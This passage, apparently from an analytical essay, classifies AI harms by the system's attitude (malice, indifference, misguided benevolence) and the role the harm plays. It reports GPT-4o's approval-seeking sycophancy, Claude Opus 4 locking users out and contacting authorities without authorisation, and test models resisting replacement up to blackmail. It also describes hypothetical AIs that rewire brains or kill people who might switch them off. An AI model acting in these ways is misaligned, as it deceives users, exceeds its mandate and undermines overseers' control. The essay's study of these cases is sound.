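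Sparrow replies that dependence has its own drawbacks. People whose lives depend on someone else's goodwill have to anticipate that person's wishes and avoid causing displeasure, as many employees know, and they find it harder to make plans. He allows that people might sometimes have good reason to become an AI's pets, but he thinks concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

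### Would a clever system make such a mistake?

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argues that many stories about well-meaning machines are incoherent, and traces the dispute to Yudkowsky's criticism of Hibbard's plan to make machines value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky asked whether a neural network trained to recognise smiling faces would also accept a microscopic picture of a smiley face, in which case a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard replied in 2006 that such an AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

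Loosemore extends this objection to similar scenarios. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, suggested that an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined a superintelligence that rewires people's brains to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore argues that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed either of these, so it is odd to call a machine that does so superintelligent.

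Yudkowsky's defence was that a trained network may not draw the boundary where its makers would. A million examples of smiling faces might not exclude the microscopic pictures, and even if they did, the AI would still fill the galaxy with smiling human faces. He thought it an extremely good idea for programmers to add code that compares the AI's goals with their intentions, but an AI that wanted its programmers to be satisfied might achieve this most fully by rewiring their brains.

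Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains first. His question and the scenario he objects to seem to involve different designs. A rule to ask first forbids the rewiring, but an AI whose goal is to have satisfied programmers may have a reason to do it.

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. He accepted that a superintelligence would understand what people meant by an instruction, perhaps better than they did, but denied that it would therefore care. He added that programmers must give a system its first goals before it is clever enough to work out what they really wanted. Once it can, it will use the goals it already has to decide whether to change them. *Superintelligence 12* summarises a similar answer from Bostrom, in which the AI knows what its makers meant, but its goal is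 to make them smile, not to do what they meant.

Loosemore's 2014 paper also argues that an intelligent system would know that some of its concepts were vague, that its probabilities contained errors, and that it had to cut its searches short. If its programmers objected that the drip was the kind of mistake a design flaw could cause, it should therefore take them seriously. In Loosemore's view, the drip scenario makes sense only if the system replies that it doesn't care, and no coherent mind could know it was fallible and still treat its conclusions as beyond question. He argues that a machine built that way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account.

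The system's goal determines whether the programmers' objection would matter. Suppose the goal is to give people what they really want, and the system assigns a 95% probability to the drip being what they want. If being right is worth 100 units and being wrong is worth −1,000, the expected value of the plan is 95 − 50 = 45 units, so the system goes ahead. If the objection lowers the probability to 50%, the expected value falls to −450 and the system stops.

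If the system wants smiles, the objection does not change how many smiles it expects from the drip, and knowing that it makes mistakes only gives it a reason to count more carefully. Loosemore is right that a benevolent system aware of its own fallibility would listen to people. But the argument does not show that every clever system would be benevolent, because a system can doubt its reasoning without doubting its goals.

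### Which faults are really benevolence?

If Bensinger is right, a system that knows its smiling people are miserable and carries on anyway cares about smiles, not about the people. In the welfare-weight model, smiles then belong in G along with paperclips, and the weight on welfare is zero. The smile maximiser would therefore count as indifferent, even though its goal involves human faces. The remaining faults of a benevolent system would be false beliefs, an incomplete idea of the good and a lack of respect for consent.

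A system can use a proxy and still care about people. A doctor who asks patients how they feel treats their answers as evidence, and stops relying on those answers if the patients turn out to be lying. If a system used reported happiness the same way and the reports misled it, it would value people's good but have a false belief about them.

The dopamine drip is not a proxy case either, if the people on it really feel pleasure. Pleasure is part of a good life, and some philosophers think it is the only part that matters in itself. A system that maximises pleasure therefore has at worst an incomplete idea of the good. It may know that people would refuse the drip but think they would be wrong to do so. Bensinger's reply explains how such a system could ignore people's wishes, but does not show that it is indifferent to their welfare.

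### What language models changed

Language models can reliably understand ordinary instructions, which no machine could do when Loosemore and Bensinger had this dispute. This supports part of what Hibbard and Loosemore expected. Developers first train a model on human writing and then draw on what it has learned when they train it to be helpful, so they don't have to give a smile detector to a machine that knows nothing else about happiness. This weakens Bensinger's point about timing, because the model can understand a great deal about what people want before developers shape its goals. Language models are also closer to the systems Loosemore favoured, in which many weak constraints interact, than to systems that follow explicit goal statements.

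Some people conclude that alignment is easier than they had thought, because models understand what users want and generally do it, and not as part of a strategy for gaining power. Others reply that the worry was never about understanding, and that we should expect good behaviour from a system too weak to do anything else. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. The AI pleases the sponsor in ordinary ways, not necessarily pretending, until it is intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

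The good behaviour of current models is evidence against the crudest version of the smile story, in which a machine misreads its instructions from the start. It is weaker evidence that they care about people, because pleasing people usually requires helping them. The cybersecurity incidents are also a reason for caution, because Claude Mythos 5 disregarded evidence it could understand. Testing whether a model cares about people's welfare requires cases where helping them conflicts with pleasing them or following instructions.

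### GPT-4o and flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

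OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which rate responses for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

This training suggests a pursuit of approval more than a mistaken concern for users' welfare. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, sometimes by exploiting the quirks of the people who evaluate a model's answers. Seeking a user's approval does not serve their welfare when they would benefit from disagreement. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) discusses reports of delusional spirals in which users told a chatbot they were afraid or unsure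 about what they were experiencing. The chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting a mundane explanation or encouraging them to check it.

A system that cared about those users should have treated their fear as a reason to change course. GPT-4o might have cared and wrongly believed that affirmation would comfort them, but the thumbs-up signal makes that explanation less likely. If that explanation is wrong, its flattery is closer to indifference than to benevolence, by the argument about proxies. The model may also have had no aim and simply acquired a habit of agreeing. Researchers could test this by comparing its answers when it believes that someone will rate them with its answers when it believes that nobody will. A system seeking approval should flatter less when it expects no rating, whereas a habit should persist.

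OpenAI also made the mistake of taking users' approval as evidence that a model update was good for them. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. Two days of monitoring how people used the model gave the company better evidence, and it reversed its decision to release the update.

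Withdrawing the update did not end flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Every model gave users more considerations for their initial leaning than against it, although newer models were no worse than older ones.

### Claude Opus 4 and the authorities

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, sometimes acted against its users when it discovered that they were doing something seriously wrong. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's account of the tests. If the model had access to a command line and was told something like "take initiative", it would frequently take bold action, which might include locking users out of computer systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement about their wrongdoing.

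The tests do not establish that this behaviour came from concern for the victims, though it looks that way. Anthropic saw it only in test environments that gave Claude unusually broad access to tools and special instructions that emphasised taking initiative, so Claude may have been doing what it thought the instructions called for, or acting out a familiar story about a whistleblower. Concern for victims would be a better explanation if Claude reported wrongdoing without such instructions and were more likely to report a fraud that endangered patients than an equally blatant offence that hurt nobody.

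Even if Claude cared about the victims, it could have harmed people by acting on a false belief. The technology site BGR notes that users might give the model incomplete or misleading information, which could lead it to accuse innocent people. The model also acted without its users' consent, but it did so for other people's sake, so this was not paternalism. Few people would say that a criminal has to consent before someone calls the police. A more reasonable complaint is that nobody had authorised the model to decide when to call the police. Anthropic advised users to be cautious with such instructions in ethically questionable situations.

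### Training a model to be virtuous

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested what happens when developers train a model to have a good character. They used constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to a written set of principles, or constitution. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the revised answers.

They compared three constitutions. The virtuous one came from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* and emphasised independent judgment, honesty, justice and self-respect. The subordinate one came from his notorious account of the "natural slave" and required the model to accept human authority and let people set ultimate goals. The generic one required the model to be helpful and harmless.

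The researchers tested whether versions of Mistral-7B, a small model, would endorse 779 statements about things like gaining power or avoiding human oversight. After the fullest training, the virtuous version gave the risky answer 53.5% of the time, the generic version 37.1% and the subordinate version 15.4%. That training included questions of the same type, so the models could have learned the answers directly. But versions trained only on ordinary safety questions ranked in the same order, at 47.9%, 39.2% and 18.7%. The order reversed on a standard test of harmful requests. After the fullest training, the virtuous version gave harmful answers 9.6% of the time, the generic version 15.8% and the subordinate version 22.5%.

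Del Pinal and colleagues then tested two larger models as assistants in fictional organisations. In one test, the assistant read emails about a decision that affected it, such as a plan to replace it or restrict its tools. The researchers measured how often it opposed the decision, with responses ranging from asking for reconsideration to blackmail. In another test, they measured how often it authorised something harmful. They also trained control models to be helpful without any constitution, and trained one Qwen model on short instructions such as "Be virtuous."

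| Model | Training | Acted against a decision | Authorised a harmful act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Helpful only | 54.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Virtuous | 51.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Short instruction to be virtuous | 43.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Subordinate | 29.3% | 63.0% |
| Mistral-Large | Helpful only | 51.6% | 78.2% |
| Mistral-Large | Virtuous | 42.5% | 63.3% |
| Mistral-Large | Subordinate | 20.2% | 82.9% |

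The controls complicate the claim in the paper's title. Models trained only to be helpful acted against decisions at least as often as the virtuous ones, so training in virtue did not create this resistance. Training in subordination reduced it. But other results suggest that virtue training can increase resistance. When a user pressed the Qwen models over several turns to give up something such as computing power or control of a process, the virtuous model scored 5.95 out of 10 for holding on to it, compared with 4.83 for the helpful-only model and 3.85 for the subordinate one.

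The measures also cover much more than dangerous behaviour. An assistant that politely asked its employer to reconsider counted as acting against the decision, and some of the statements were about wanting to be more creative. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that they measured dispositions that would be risky in a very capable AI, not what such an AI would ultimately want or how it would treat people.

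The experiment is an even weaker test of benevolence, because the virtuous constitution makes the AI's own excellence the ultimate good and does not tell the model to value people's welfare for its own sake. It calls helping people commendable insofar as it helps the AI exercise its virtues. A model that followed this constitution perfectly might refuse to hurt anyone and still have a welfare weight of zero. The virtuous Qwen model's low rate of harmful acts could reflect concern for the victims or for its own integrity, and the tests cannot distinguish these motives.

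The subordinate constitution gives more prominence to human flourishing, but leaves people to decide what to pursue. Unlike Williamson's robots, a model that followed it would be unlikely to impose its own idea of the good on anyone. But the subordinate Qwen model authorised harmful acts in 63% of runs, because the person giving an order is often not the person the order will hurt.

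## Are the two schemes independent?

Most people who learned that an AI had harmed someone out of indifference would guess that the harm was a side effect, and if they learned instead that the harm was the AI's goal, they would guess that it hated its victims. "Independent" can mean at least three things here, and if the attitude scheme and the role scheme were independent in every sense, these guesses would have no basis.

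The possibility claim is that any attitude can go with any role, so none of the nine combinations contradicts itself. The no-information claim is that knowing a system's attitude doesn't help anyone predict the role of the harm it causes, or the reverse. In terms of probability,

P(role | attitude) = P(role)

for every attitude and every role. This is the more demanding claim. If malice and indifference both occur, and harm is sometimes an end, then a single impossible combination is enough to break the equation, because learning the attitude would rule out a role.

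The claim that the two schemes address different questions means only that their labels record different facts, so neither label can replace the other. The labels can still be correlated, just as taller people tend to be heavier even though height alone doesn't determine weight.

### The nine combinations

The table gives an example of each combination. For one of them, *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) describes a hypothetical superintelligence that exterminates humanity because it wants to eliminate human sadness, which cannot exist without humans.

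| Attitude | Harm as an end | Harm as a means | Harm as a by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | An AI poisons a town's water because it wants the residents to suffer | An AI that hates people cuts off a town's water until the residents hand over a weapon | An AI that hates people dumps waste in a river, not knowing that a town drinks from it |
| Indifference | A cancer-research AI with a reversed goal causes as many cases as it can | The paperclip system kills farmers who might switch it off | The paperclip system paves the farms, and people starve |
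| Misguided benevolence | An AI makes people suffer because it thinks suffering is part of a good life | An AI exterminates humanity to end sadness | An AI adds a chemical to the water to prevent a disease, and the chemical makes people ill |

Two of these cases need a qualification. The AI that ends sadness is benevolent only if it cares about people and thinks that freedom from sadness is all that matters to them. If it just wants total sadness to be zero, it is as indifferent as the smile maximiser. When the malicious AI cuts off the water, the residents' thirst is an end as well as a means, because a malicious system values any harm it expects to cause.

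The difficult combinations are indifference with harm as an end, benevolence with harm as an end, and malice with harm as a by-product.

### Wanting a harmful state without wanting harm

An indifferent system gives human welfare no weight, so making people worse off cannot be one of its ultimate goals. But it can have a goal whose achievement makes them worse off.

The reversed cancer system aims to produce tumours. Suppose each tumour adds 1 unit to G and takes 50 units from the patient's welfare, and the welfare weight a is zero. The system values each tumour at 1 unit, and would do so even if tumours were harmless. Now take a malicious system that places no value on tumours themselves but has a welfare weight of −0.02. It also values each tumour at 1 unit, because −0.02 × −50 = 1, but it would place no value on a harmless one. While tumours are harmful, the two systems might make the same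 choices. To distinguish them, we have to ask what they would do if tumours were harmless.

Psychologists draw a similar line when they define aggression. Anderson and Bushman (2002), in *Human Aggression*, require the aggressor to believe that the victim wants to avoid the harm, so they exclude the pain of sexual masochism, which the masochist has asked for. A system that valued pain as a pattern of nerve signals would be as satisfied by a willing masochist's pain as by anyone else's, but a malicious system would no longer want to inflict it if it learned that the masochist was better off for it.

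This test fails when the state a system wants cannot be separated from the harm. If its final goal is to maximise despair, nobody can offer it a harmless version to see whether it would accept that instead. Describing the system as indifferent to welfare but drawn to despair predicts the same choices as describing it as malicious. Under the preference reading of attitude, which is based on the trade-offs a system would make, it is therefore malicious. The closer a goal is to human welfare itself, the harder it is to classify the system as indifferent.

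A critic could say that in the tumour example the system's end is the tumour and the patient's suffering is only a by-product, since the system would keep the same plan if tumours were painless. This is the problem of closeness again, applied to ends instead of means. If a tumour is itself a harm to the body, the system has a harm as its end, but if it only causes harm, the example belongs in the by-product column. The first reading is more natural because illness seems to be a harm in itself, but other cases would be harder to settle.

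Some goals sound like harm for its own sake but don't have people's deaths as their end. Torres mentions a machine that believes it must purify the Earth of humanity because God wills it. If the machine wants to obey God, removing people is a means of obeying. If it wants an Earth without people, that goal might be met equally well if everyone moved to Mars and lived happily there.

### Suffering as improving or deserved

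A benevolent system can have harm as an end only if it misunderstands what is good for people. It might believe, for example, that suffering improves them.

When a misguidedly benevolent AI makes people suffer for their own good, the suffering is usually a means. For example, an AI that looks after children might give them needlessly hard lives to build their character. Researchers could offer it a harmless drug that produced the same character without the hardship. If it accepted, the hardship was a means. But it might refuse because it thinks a life of suffering bravely endured is better in itself, whatever character results. In that case its faulty measure of welfare, W′, counts suffering itself as a good, and the suffering is an end.

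This system wants people to suffer, but it doesn't want them to be harmed. If it became convinced that suffering made people's lives worse, it would stop, whereas a malicious system would have more reason to continue.

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, argue that many violent people think they are doing right, such as a husband who avenges his wife's murder or a voter who supports the death penalty. On their account, such people want a victim who can deserve blame, feel the pain and understand what it is for. The victim's suffering is a means if the punishment is meant to deter others, but an end if the victim is punished only because they deserve it.

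Whether a punishing AI is benevolent depends on why it values the punishment. It might think that paying for a crime is good for the criminal, in which case it resembles the AI that admires endurance. Or it might accept that punishment is bad for the criminal but value justice for its own sake. The value of justice then belongs in G, where it competes with the system's concern for the criminal. Let j be the value it places on each unit of welfare that a wrongdoer loses as punishment. Its overall weight on that person's welfare is

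a − j

With a = 0.1 and j = 0.3, the system's weight on the wrongdoer's welfare is −0.2, so it would give up some of its other goals to make the wrongdoer worse off. Its weight on everyone else's welfare is still 0.1. The system is both vengeful and benevolent, and a single label would hide one of these attitudes. The attitude scheme works better here if it describes the system's attitude to each victim.

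This attitude differs from malice even toward the wrongdoer, because it has a limit. Once the wrongdoer has suffered as much as the system thinks the crime deserves, j no longer applies and the weight returns to 0.1, whereas a malicious system would continue to inflict suffering. The limit protects nobody if the system thinks that ordinary people deserve endless punishment.

### A hostile system's side effects

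The remaining difficult case is a system that wants people to be worse off but harms them as a by-product of something else. Suppose an AI runs a factory beside a river and can choose between three plans. Plan A filters the factory's waste and harms nobody. Plan B skips the filter, which raises production slightly but pollutes the drinking water downstream. Plan C stops production and uses the factory only to poison the river. The table shows the value of everything else the AI cares about (G), the effect on human welfare (W), and the total value U = G + aW for three values of the welfare weight a.

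| Plan | G | W | U if a = 0.1 | U if a = 0 | U if a = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: filter the waste | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B: skip the filter | 10 | −5 | 9.5 | 10 | 10.25 |
| C: poison the river | 0 | −100 | −10 | 0 | 5 |

All three systems choose plan B, so the people downstream suffer the same harm whether the AI cares about them a little, doesn't care about them, or wishes them ill. The system with a weight of 0.1 fully understands the harm but cares too little about it. A system with misguided benevolence could make the same choice. If it had a weight of 0.5 but wrongly believed that the pollution would reduce people's welfare by only 1 unit, it would also value plan B at 9.5.

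The weight has to change considerably before the choice does. A system prefers A to B when

9 > 10 − 5a, or a > 0.2

and prefers C to B when

−100a > 10 − 5a, or a < −10/95, which is about −0.105

Anyone who saw only that the AI had chosen plan B could not tell where its weight lay between these two values.

The role of the pollution is harder to determine when the weight is −0.05. One test is counterfactual: would the AI choose the same plan without the harm? If the waste did nothing to the water, plan B would be worth 10 units, still more than plan A, so the AI would choose it anyway and the pollution is a by-product. Another test is whether the AI wants the harm. The pollution adds 0.25 units to the plan's value, and the AI would sacrifice up to 0.25 units of G to keep it, so by this test the pollution is an end.

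The formal definition of intention from Ward and colleagues gives the same result as the test by desire. If plan A were guaranteed to produce as much as plan B, it would be worth 10 units, and the AI would still prefer B, at 10.25, because B also hurts people. The pollution is therefore part of its reason for choosing B over A. The same is true for any negative weight, however small, whenever the AI foresees that its plan will leave people worse off than the alternative would.

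The test by desire identifies what the AI values, and the counterfactual test shows that its malice made no difference to what it did. The role tests check for ends before by-products, so they classify the pollution as an end. It is an odd one, because the AI would have acted the same way even if it had not wanted the pollution.

A malicious system can still cause harm as a by-product if it doesn't foresee the harm, like a man who accidentally runs over the uncle he is on his way to murder.

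In another case, the system foresees the harm. Suppose the filter breaks and the AI must choose between B and C. With a weight of −0.05, it chooses B. If C could match B's production, C would be worth 15 units and the AI would switch to it. B does less harm than C would, so the AI chooses B only for its production. The pollution is not part of its reason, even though the AI values it. Whether the pollution counts as a by-product depends on whether the role scheme classifies harm by what a system values or by why it chose one plan over another.

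Whether all nine combinations of attitude and role are possible depends on what counts as having harm as an end. All nine are possible if a system has harm as an end whenever it values a state that is in fact harmful. If the system must also want that state because it is harmful, then by definition only a malicious system can have harm as an end, and two of the nine combinations are impossible.

### What one label reveals about the other

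On the strict reading, the no-information claim is also false, because anyone who knows that harm was an end knows that the system was malicious. It is false on the loose reading too, because a system's attitude affects which plans it chooses, which makes its choices evidence of its attitude.

Take an observer of the factory who at first considers every weight between −0.5 and 0.5 equally likely, which gives a 50% chance of malice. If the AI chooses plan C, its weight must be below −0.105, so the observer can be certain that it is malicious. If it chooses plan A, the observer can rule malice out. If it chooses plan B, the weight lies between −0.105 and 0.2, and the chance of malice falls to

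0.105 / 0.305 ≈ 34%

These figures depend on the invented plans and starting assumptions. An observer who started out expecting an AI that cared a great deal about people would become more suspicious after seeing plan B, not less. But the estimated chance of malice would stay exactly the same only by coincidence. Plan C is much stronger evidence about the AI's attitude than plan B, because the AI gives up all its production to hurt people, which a system with any other attitude would have no reason to do.

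Some evidence suggests that attitude and role are also linked in people. Rai and colleagues studied dehumanisation, meaning the failure to see another person as having a mind that plans, feels pain and loves. They compared instrumental violence, in which people harm others to achieve something else, with moral violence, in which people harm those they think deserve it. In one experiment, Americans rated their approval of harmful practices and then the mental capacities of the victims. Those who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of using them, and the correlation between perceived mind and approval was −0.39. For executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers, it was −0.01.

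In another experiment, participants imagined they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. When the reward was $2 million, their average willingness on a seven-point scale was 4.64 if the story called the stranger only "a man", but 3.90 if it gave him a name and a personality. When the reason was that he recruited poor young women into prostitution, the description hardly mattered (4.04 and 4.13). The difference between the two patterns was only marginally significant, but in 2024 Holzmeister and colleagues successfully replicated the work of Rai and colleagues.

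Failing to notice that someone has a mind is close to, though not the same as, giving their welfare no weight, and Rai and colleagues describe the result as apathy toward victims' suffering. If they are right, indifference makes people more willing to harm others for gain but not more willing to harm them as an end, as we would expect from the two schemes. The experiments cannot show whether indifference is more closely associated with harm as a means or harm as a by-product, because the researchers classed both as instrumental violence. For instance, they describe the deaths of Iraqi civilians in drone strikes on terrorists as a means. By the role tests, those deaths are by-products, because the strikes would have worked just as well with no civilians nearby.

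Other psychologists dispute the finding. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, combined earlier research on 128,022 people and found that dehumanisation is distinct from dislike and has its own strong link with support for violence. They argue that it can encourage moral violence too, because people who see a group as less than human may consider it beyond redemption and feel justified in attacking it. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* likewise found that people who felt more anger, disgust or contempt toward criminals dehumanised them more, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.37.

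Part of the disagreement may come from differences in measurement. Rai and colleagues asked about specific mental capacities. In much of the research that Landry and colleagues discuss, people see a picture of an ape-like ancestor gradually becoming an upright human and use it to rate how "evolved" a group is. Someone could place a murderer near the ape-like end and still think that the murderer plans, suffers and deserves punishment.

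Research on aggressive children shows how easily measurement can make motives seem linked. According to *Do Distinct Groups of Reactively and Proactively Aggressive Children Exist*, older questionnaires paired the same act with different motives, such as hitting when angry and hitting for fun. Children who hit a lot scored high on both, so the two motives seemed to go together. When newer questionnaires measure motive separately from how often a child is aggressive, the correlation almost disappears.

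People testing AI systems could make the same mistake. If a grader infers from one vicious sentence both that a model is hostile and that harm was its goal, the two labels will always agree, but only because they rest on the same evidence. To find out how closely attitude and role are linked in AI, researchers would need to estimate a model's attitude from its choices in many unrelated tasks, not from the harm whose role they are trying to identify.

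### Typologies of human violence

Psychologists have argued for decades over the traditional division between hostile and instrumental aggression, which combines attitude with role. As Anderson and Bushman describe it, hostile aggression is an impulsive, angry reaction to provocation whose ultimate aim is to hurt the victim, while instrumental aggression is a premeditated way of getting something else. Defining hostile aggression this way assumes that anger, a lack of planning and harm as the ultimate aim occur together.

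Hostile and instrumental aggression often can't be separated cleanly. In *Is It Time to Pull the Plug on the Hostile Versus Instrumental Aggression Dichotomy?* (2001), Bushman and Anderson objected that the division confuses the purpose of an act with how much thought goes into it. An experienced robber may threaten people out of habit, while someone in a rage may plan revenge for months. They also argued that the division can't account for mixed motives, as when someone hits a bully both to hurt him and to stop him from bullying again. They concluded that the dichotomy had "outlived its usefulness" for describing fundamentally different kinds of human aggression.

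They solved this by distinguishing an aggressor's immediate goal from the ultimate one. A robber and an attacker both have the immediate goal of harming the victim, but the robber's ultimate goal is usually money, while the attacker's is usually the harm itself. This is the role scheme's distinction between means and ends, and it no longer depends on whether anyone is angry. Anderson and Huesmann (2003), in a handbook chapter also titled *Human Aggression*, replaced the categories with four scales. The scales measure how much hostile emotion is present, how automatic the act is, how far its main goal is to harm the victim rather than benefit the aggressor, and how much the aggressor considers the consequences. A cold-blooded act of revenge could score low on emotion and high on the goal of harm.

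*Relations among appetitive aggression, post-traumatic stress and motives for demobilization*, a study of former combatants in Colombia, argues that meta-analyses still support the older division of aggression into two forms. It also describes "appetitive aggression", which is not driven by self-defence or by rewards such as resources or status. This seems to be the human behaviour closest to harm as an end. Howard, in *Personality disorders and violence*, also keeps categories but combines two distinctions. An act may be impulsive or controlled, and its motive may be appetitive (seeking something pleasant) or aversive (getting rid of something unpleasant). One of the four resulting types is impulsive violence by someone who enjoys making others suffer.

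These typologies barely cover harmful by-products, because defining aggression as intended harm excludes them. Anderson and Bushman do not count accidents as aggression, nor the pain a dentist causes while helping a patient. The paperclip famine would not count either. Research on aggression can therefore support a distinction between harm as an end and harm as a means, but it offers little evidence about harm as a side effect, which is the kind an indifferent AI would be most likely to cause.

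In *Evil*, the psychologist Roy Baumeister organises human cruelty by its causes, with chapters on greed, lust and ambition (which he calls "evil as a means to an end"), on egotism and revenge, on "true believers and idealists", and on the joy of hurting. The first heading gives the role of the harm, the idealists' heading describes what the perpetrators are like, and the joy of hurting covers both. The list is a reasonable guide to why people do terrible things, but its headings can overlap. A crusader who sincerely believed he was doing God's work and killed to capture a city was an idealist for whom killing was a means. In the grid he would have a place in each scheme, whereas a reader using the list has to choose one heading or use two.

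Torres (2023) comes closest to the two-scheme approach in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*. Torres says that earlier work on people who might destroy the world had focused on who they were and what motivated them, and adds a separate axis for what they aim to do: kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off a global or apocalyptic war, or cause human extinction. Torres calls this axis "largely orthogonal" to motives, meaning that aims and motives vary mostly independently.

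Two cases in Torres's earlier paper illustrate how people with similar motives can have very different aims. The teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 seem to have wanted revenge for bullying, and they tried to kill as many people as they could. Marvin Heemeyer, a welder in Colorado, also wanted revenge after a long dispute with his town. In 2004 he drove an armoured bulldozer through one building after another, but according to some sympathetic residents he went out of his way not to injure anyone.

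The word "largely" matters because Torres also argues that anyone who wants human extinction has to be willing to die with everyone else. This rules out most states and political terrorists, since they want to survive and change the world. So an agent's type is some evidence of its likely aims. Torres's axes also differ slightly from attitude and role. All four aims are things the agent is trying to bring about, so they exclude catastrophes that are only side effects. Torres deals with those separately, under a distinction between "error" and "terror".

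*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) rates six kinds of catastrophe on seven dimensions, one of which is intent. Attitude and role would both come under intent in the everyday sense, but they are different facts. A system's attitude persists across many choices, while a role belongs to one harm in one plan. The paperclip system has a single attitude but causes harm both as a means and as a by-product. In the factory example, the pollution is a by-product whether the system cares a little or not at all.

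Only one of the three claims, that the two schemes answer different questions, therefore holds without qualification. It also explains what is wrong with the common contrast between a malicious AI and one that harms people as a side effect. That contrast compares an attitude with the role harm plays, and it leaves out the farmers, whom the paperclip system killed deliberately but without malice.

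## Cases that each scheme sorts badly

The paperclip system is easy to classify because it is a single, coherent agent with an unchanging goal of its own that has nothing to do with people. When a system lacks one of these features, at least one of the schemes sorts it badly.

### Collectors, zookeepers and conservationists

An AI could take a deep interest in people without wishing them well. It might want to collect one human of every kind, keep a healthy breeding population in captivity, or conserve the human species but in a form it prefers.

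*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the comparison between an AI that preserves humanity and people who preserve nature according to their own tastes. People campaign for pandas but ignore the giant earwig. With good enough technology, they might alter screwworm flies, whose larvae eat their way out of living animals, to lay their eggs in plants instead. An AI with a similar drive might find some human states of mind abhorrent and make a new breed of people without loneliness, or without music. According to the supplement, an AI's motives are unlikely to resemble human ones even this much.

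However, people would alter the fly mainly out of sympathy for its victims, and an AI that removed loneliness out of sympathy would be a case of misguided benevolence. Such an AI would have a reason to stop if evidence showed that the edited people were worse off, while an AI that edited people to suit its taste would carry on.

The attitude scheme classifies an AI of the second sort, such as the collector, as indifferent. This is correct by definition but misleading, because the same label covers the paperclip system, which could achieve its goal on a planet without people. The collector needs people to achieve its goal, so it might keep some of them alive forever, regardless of their wishes.

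The role scheme sorts this case better, since captivity is a means of keeping the collection together. The edited humans are harder to place, because a mind without loneliness is itself what the conservationist wants. If that mind is worse off, the harm counts as an end on the loose reading, because the AI values a state that is in fact harmful. It doesn't count as one on the strict reading, because the AI doesn't value the state for being harmful.

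A small repair is to classify a system by what its goal is about, asking whether it would lose something it values for its own sake if people had never existed. The collector would, but a system that only wants people's carbon would not. The test also separates the smile maximiser and the reversed cancer system from the paperclip system. Its boundary is blurred, though, because a system that collects songs needs people to write them but might value songs written by machines just as much.

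### Valuing some people and disregarding others

A single welfare weight describes a system accurately only if the system cares equally about everyone. Suppose its weight is 0.01 for northerners and 0.001 for southerners. As before, paving the farms adds 5 units to G and takes 1,000 units of welfare from the people who depend on them. If those people are northerners, the system counts a loss of 10 and leaves the farms alone. If they are southerners, it counts a loss of 1 and paves. The average weight, 0.0055, would give a loss of 5.5, so anyone who relied on it would wrongly expect the system to leave the farms alone in both cases.

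The attitude scheme has no good label for a system that cares about everyone but too little about southerners. If the system gave southerners no weight at all, it would be benevolent toward half its potential victims and indifferent to the rest. The role scheme can classify the case easily, because the famine it causes in the south is a by-product.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that language models make distinctions of this kind. They gave models pairs of outcomes, asked which state of the world they would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". After asking each question in both orders, they fitted a statistical model in which the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

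P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The further apart the averages are, the more reliably the model chooses the better outcome.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = k ln N + b

where N is the number of people saved. They found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the blogger Arctotherium, puts the original ratio between American and Nigerian lives at roughly 20 to 1.

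These ratios depend on how much the model's preferences change with the number of people saved. If two countries have the same slope k and their curves are a distance d apart, the exchange rate is e^(d/k). When k is small, the model hardly distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a hundred, so even a slight preference between countries produces a very large exchange rate.

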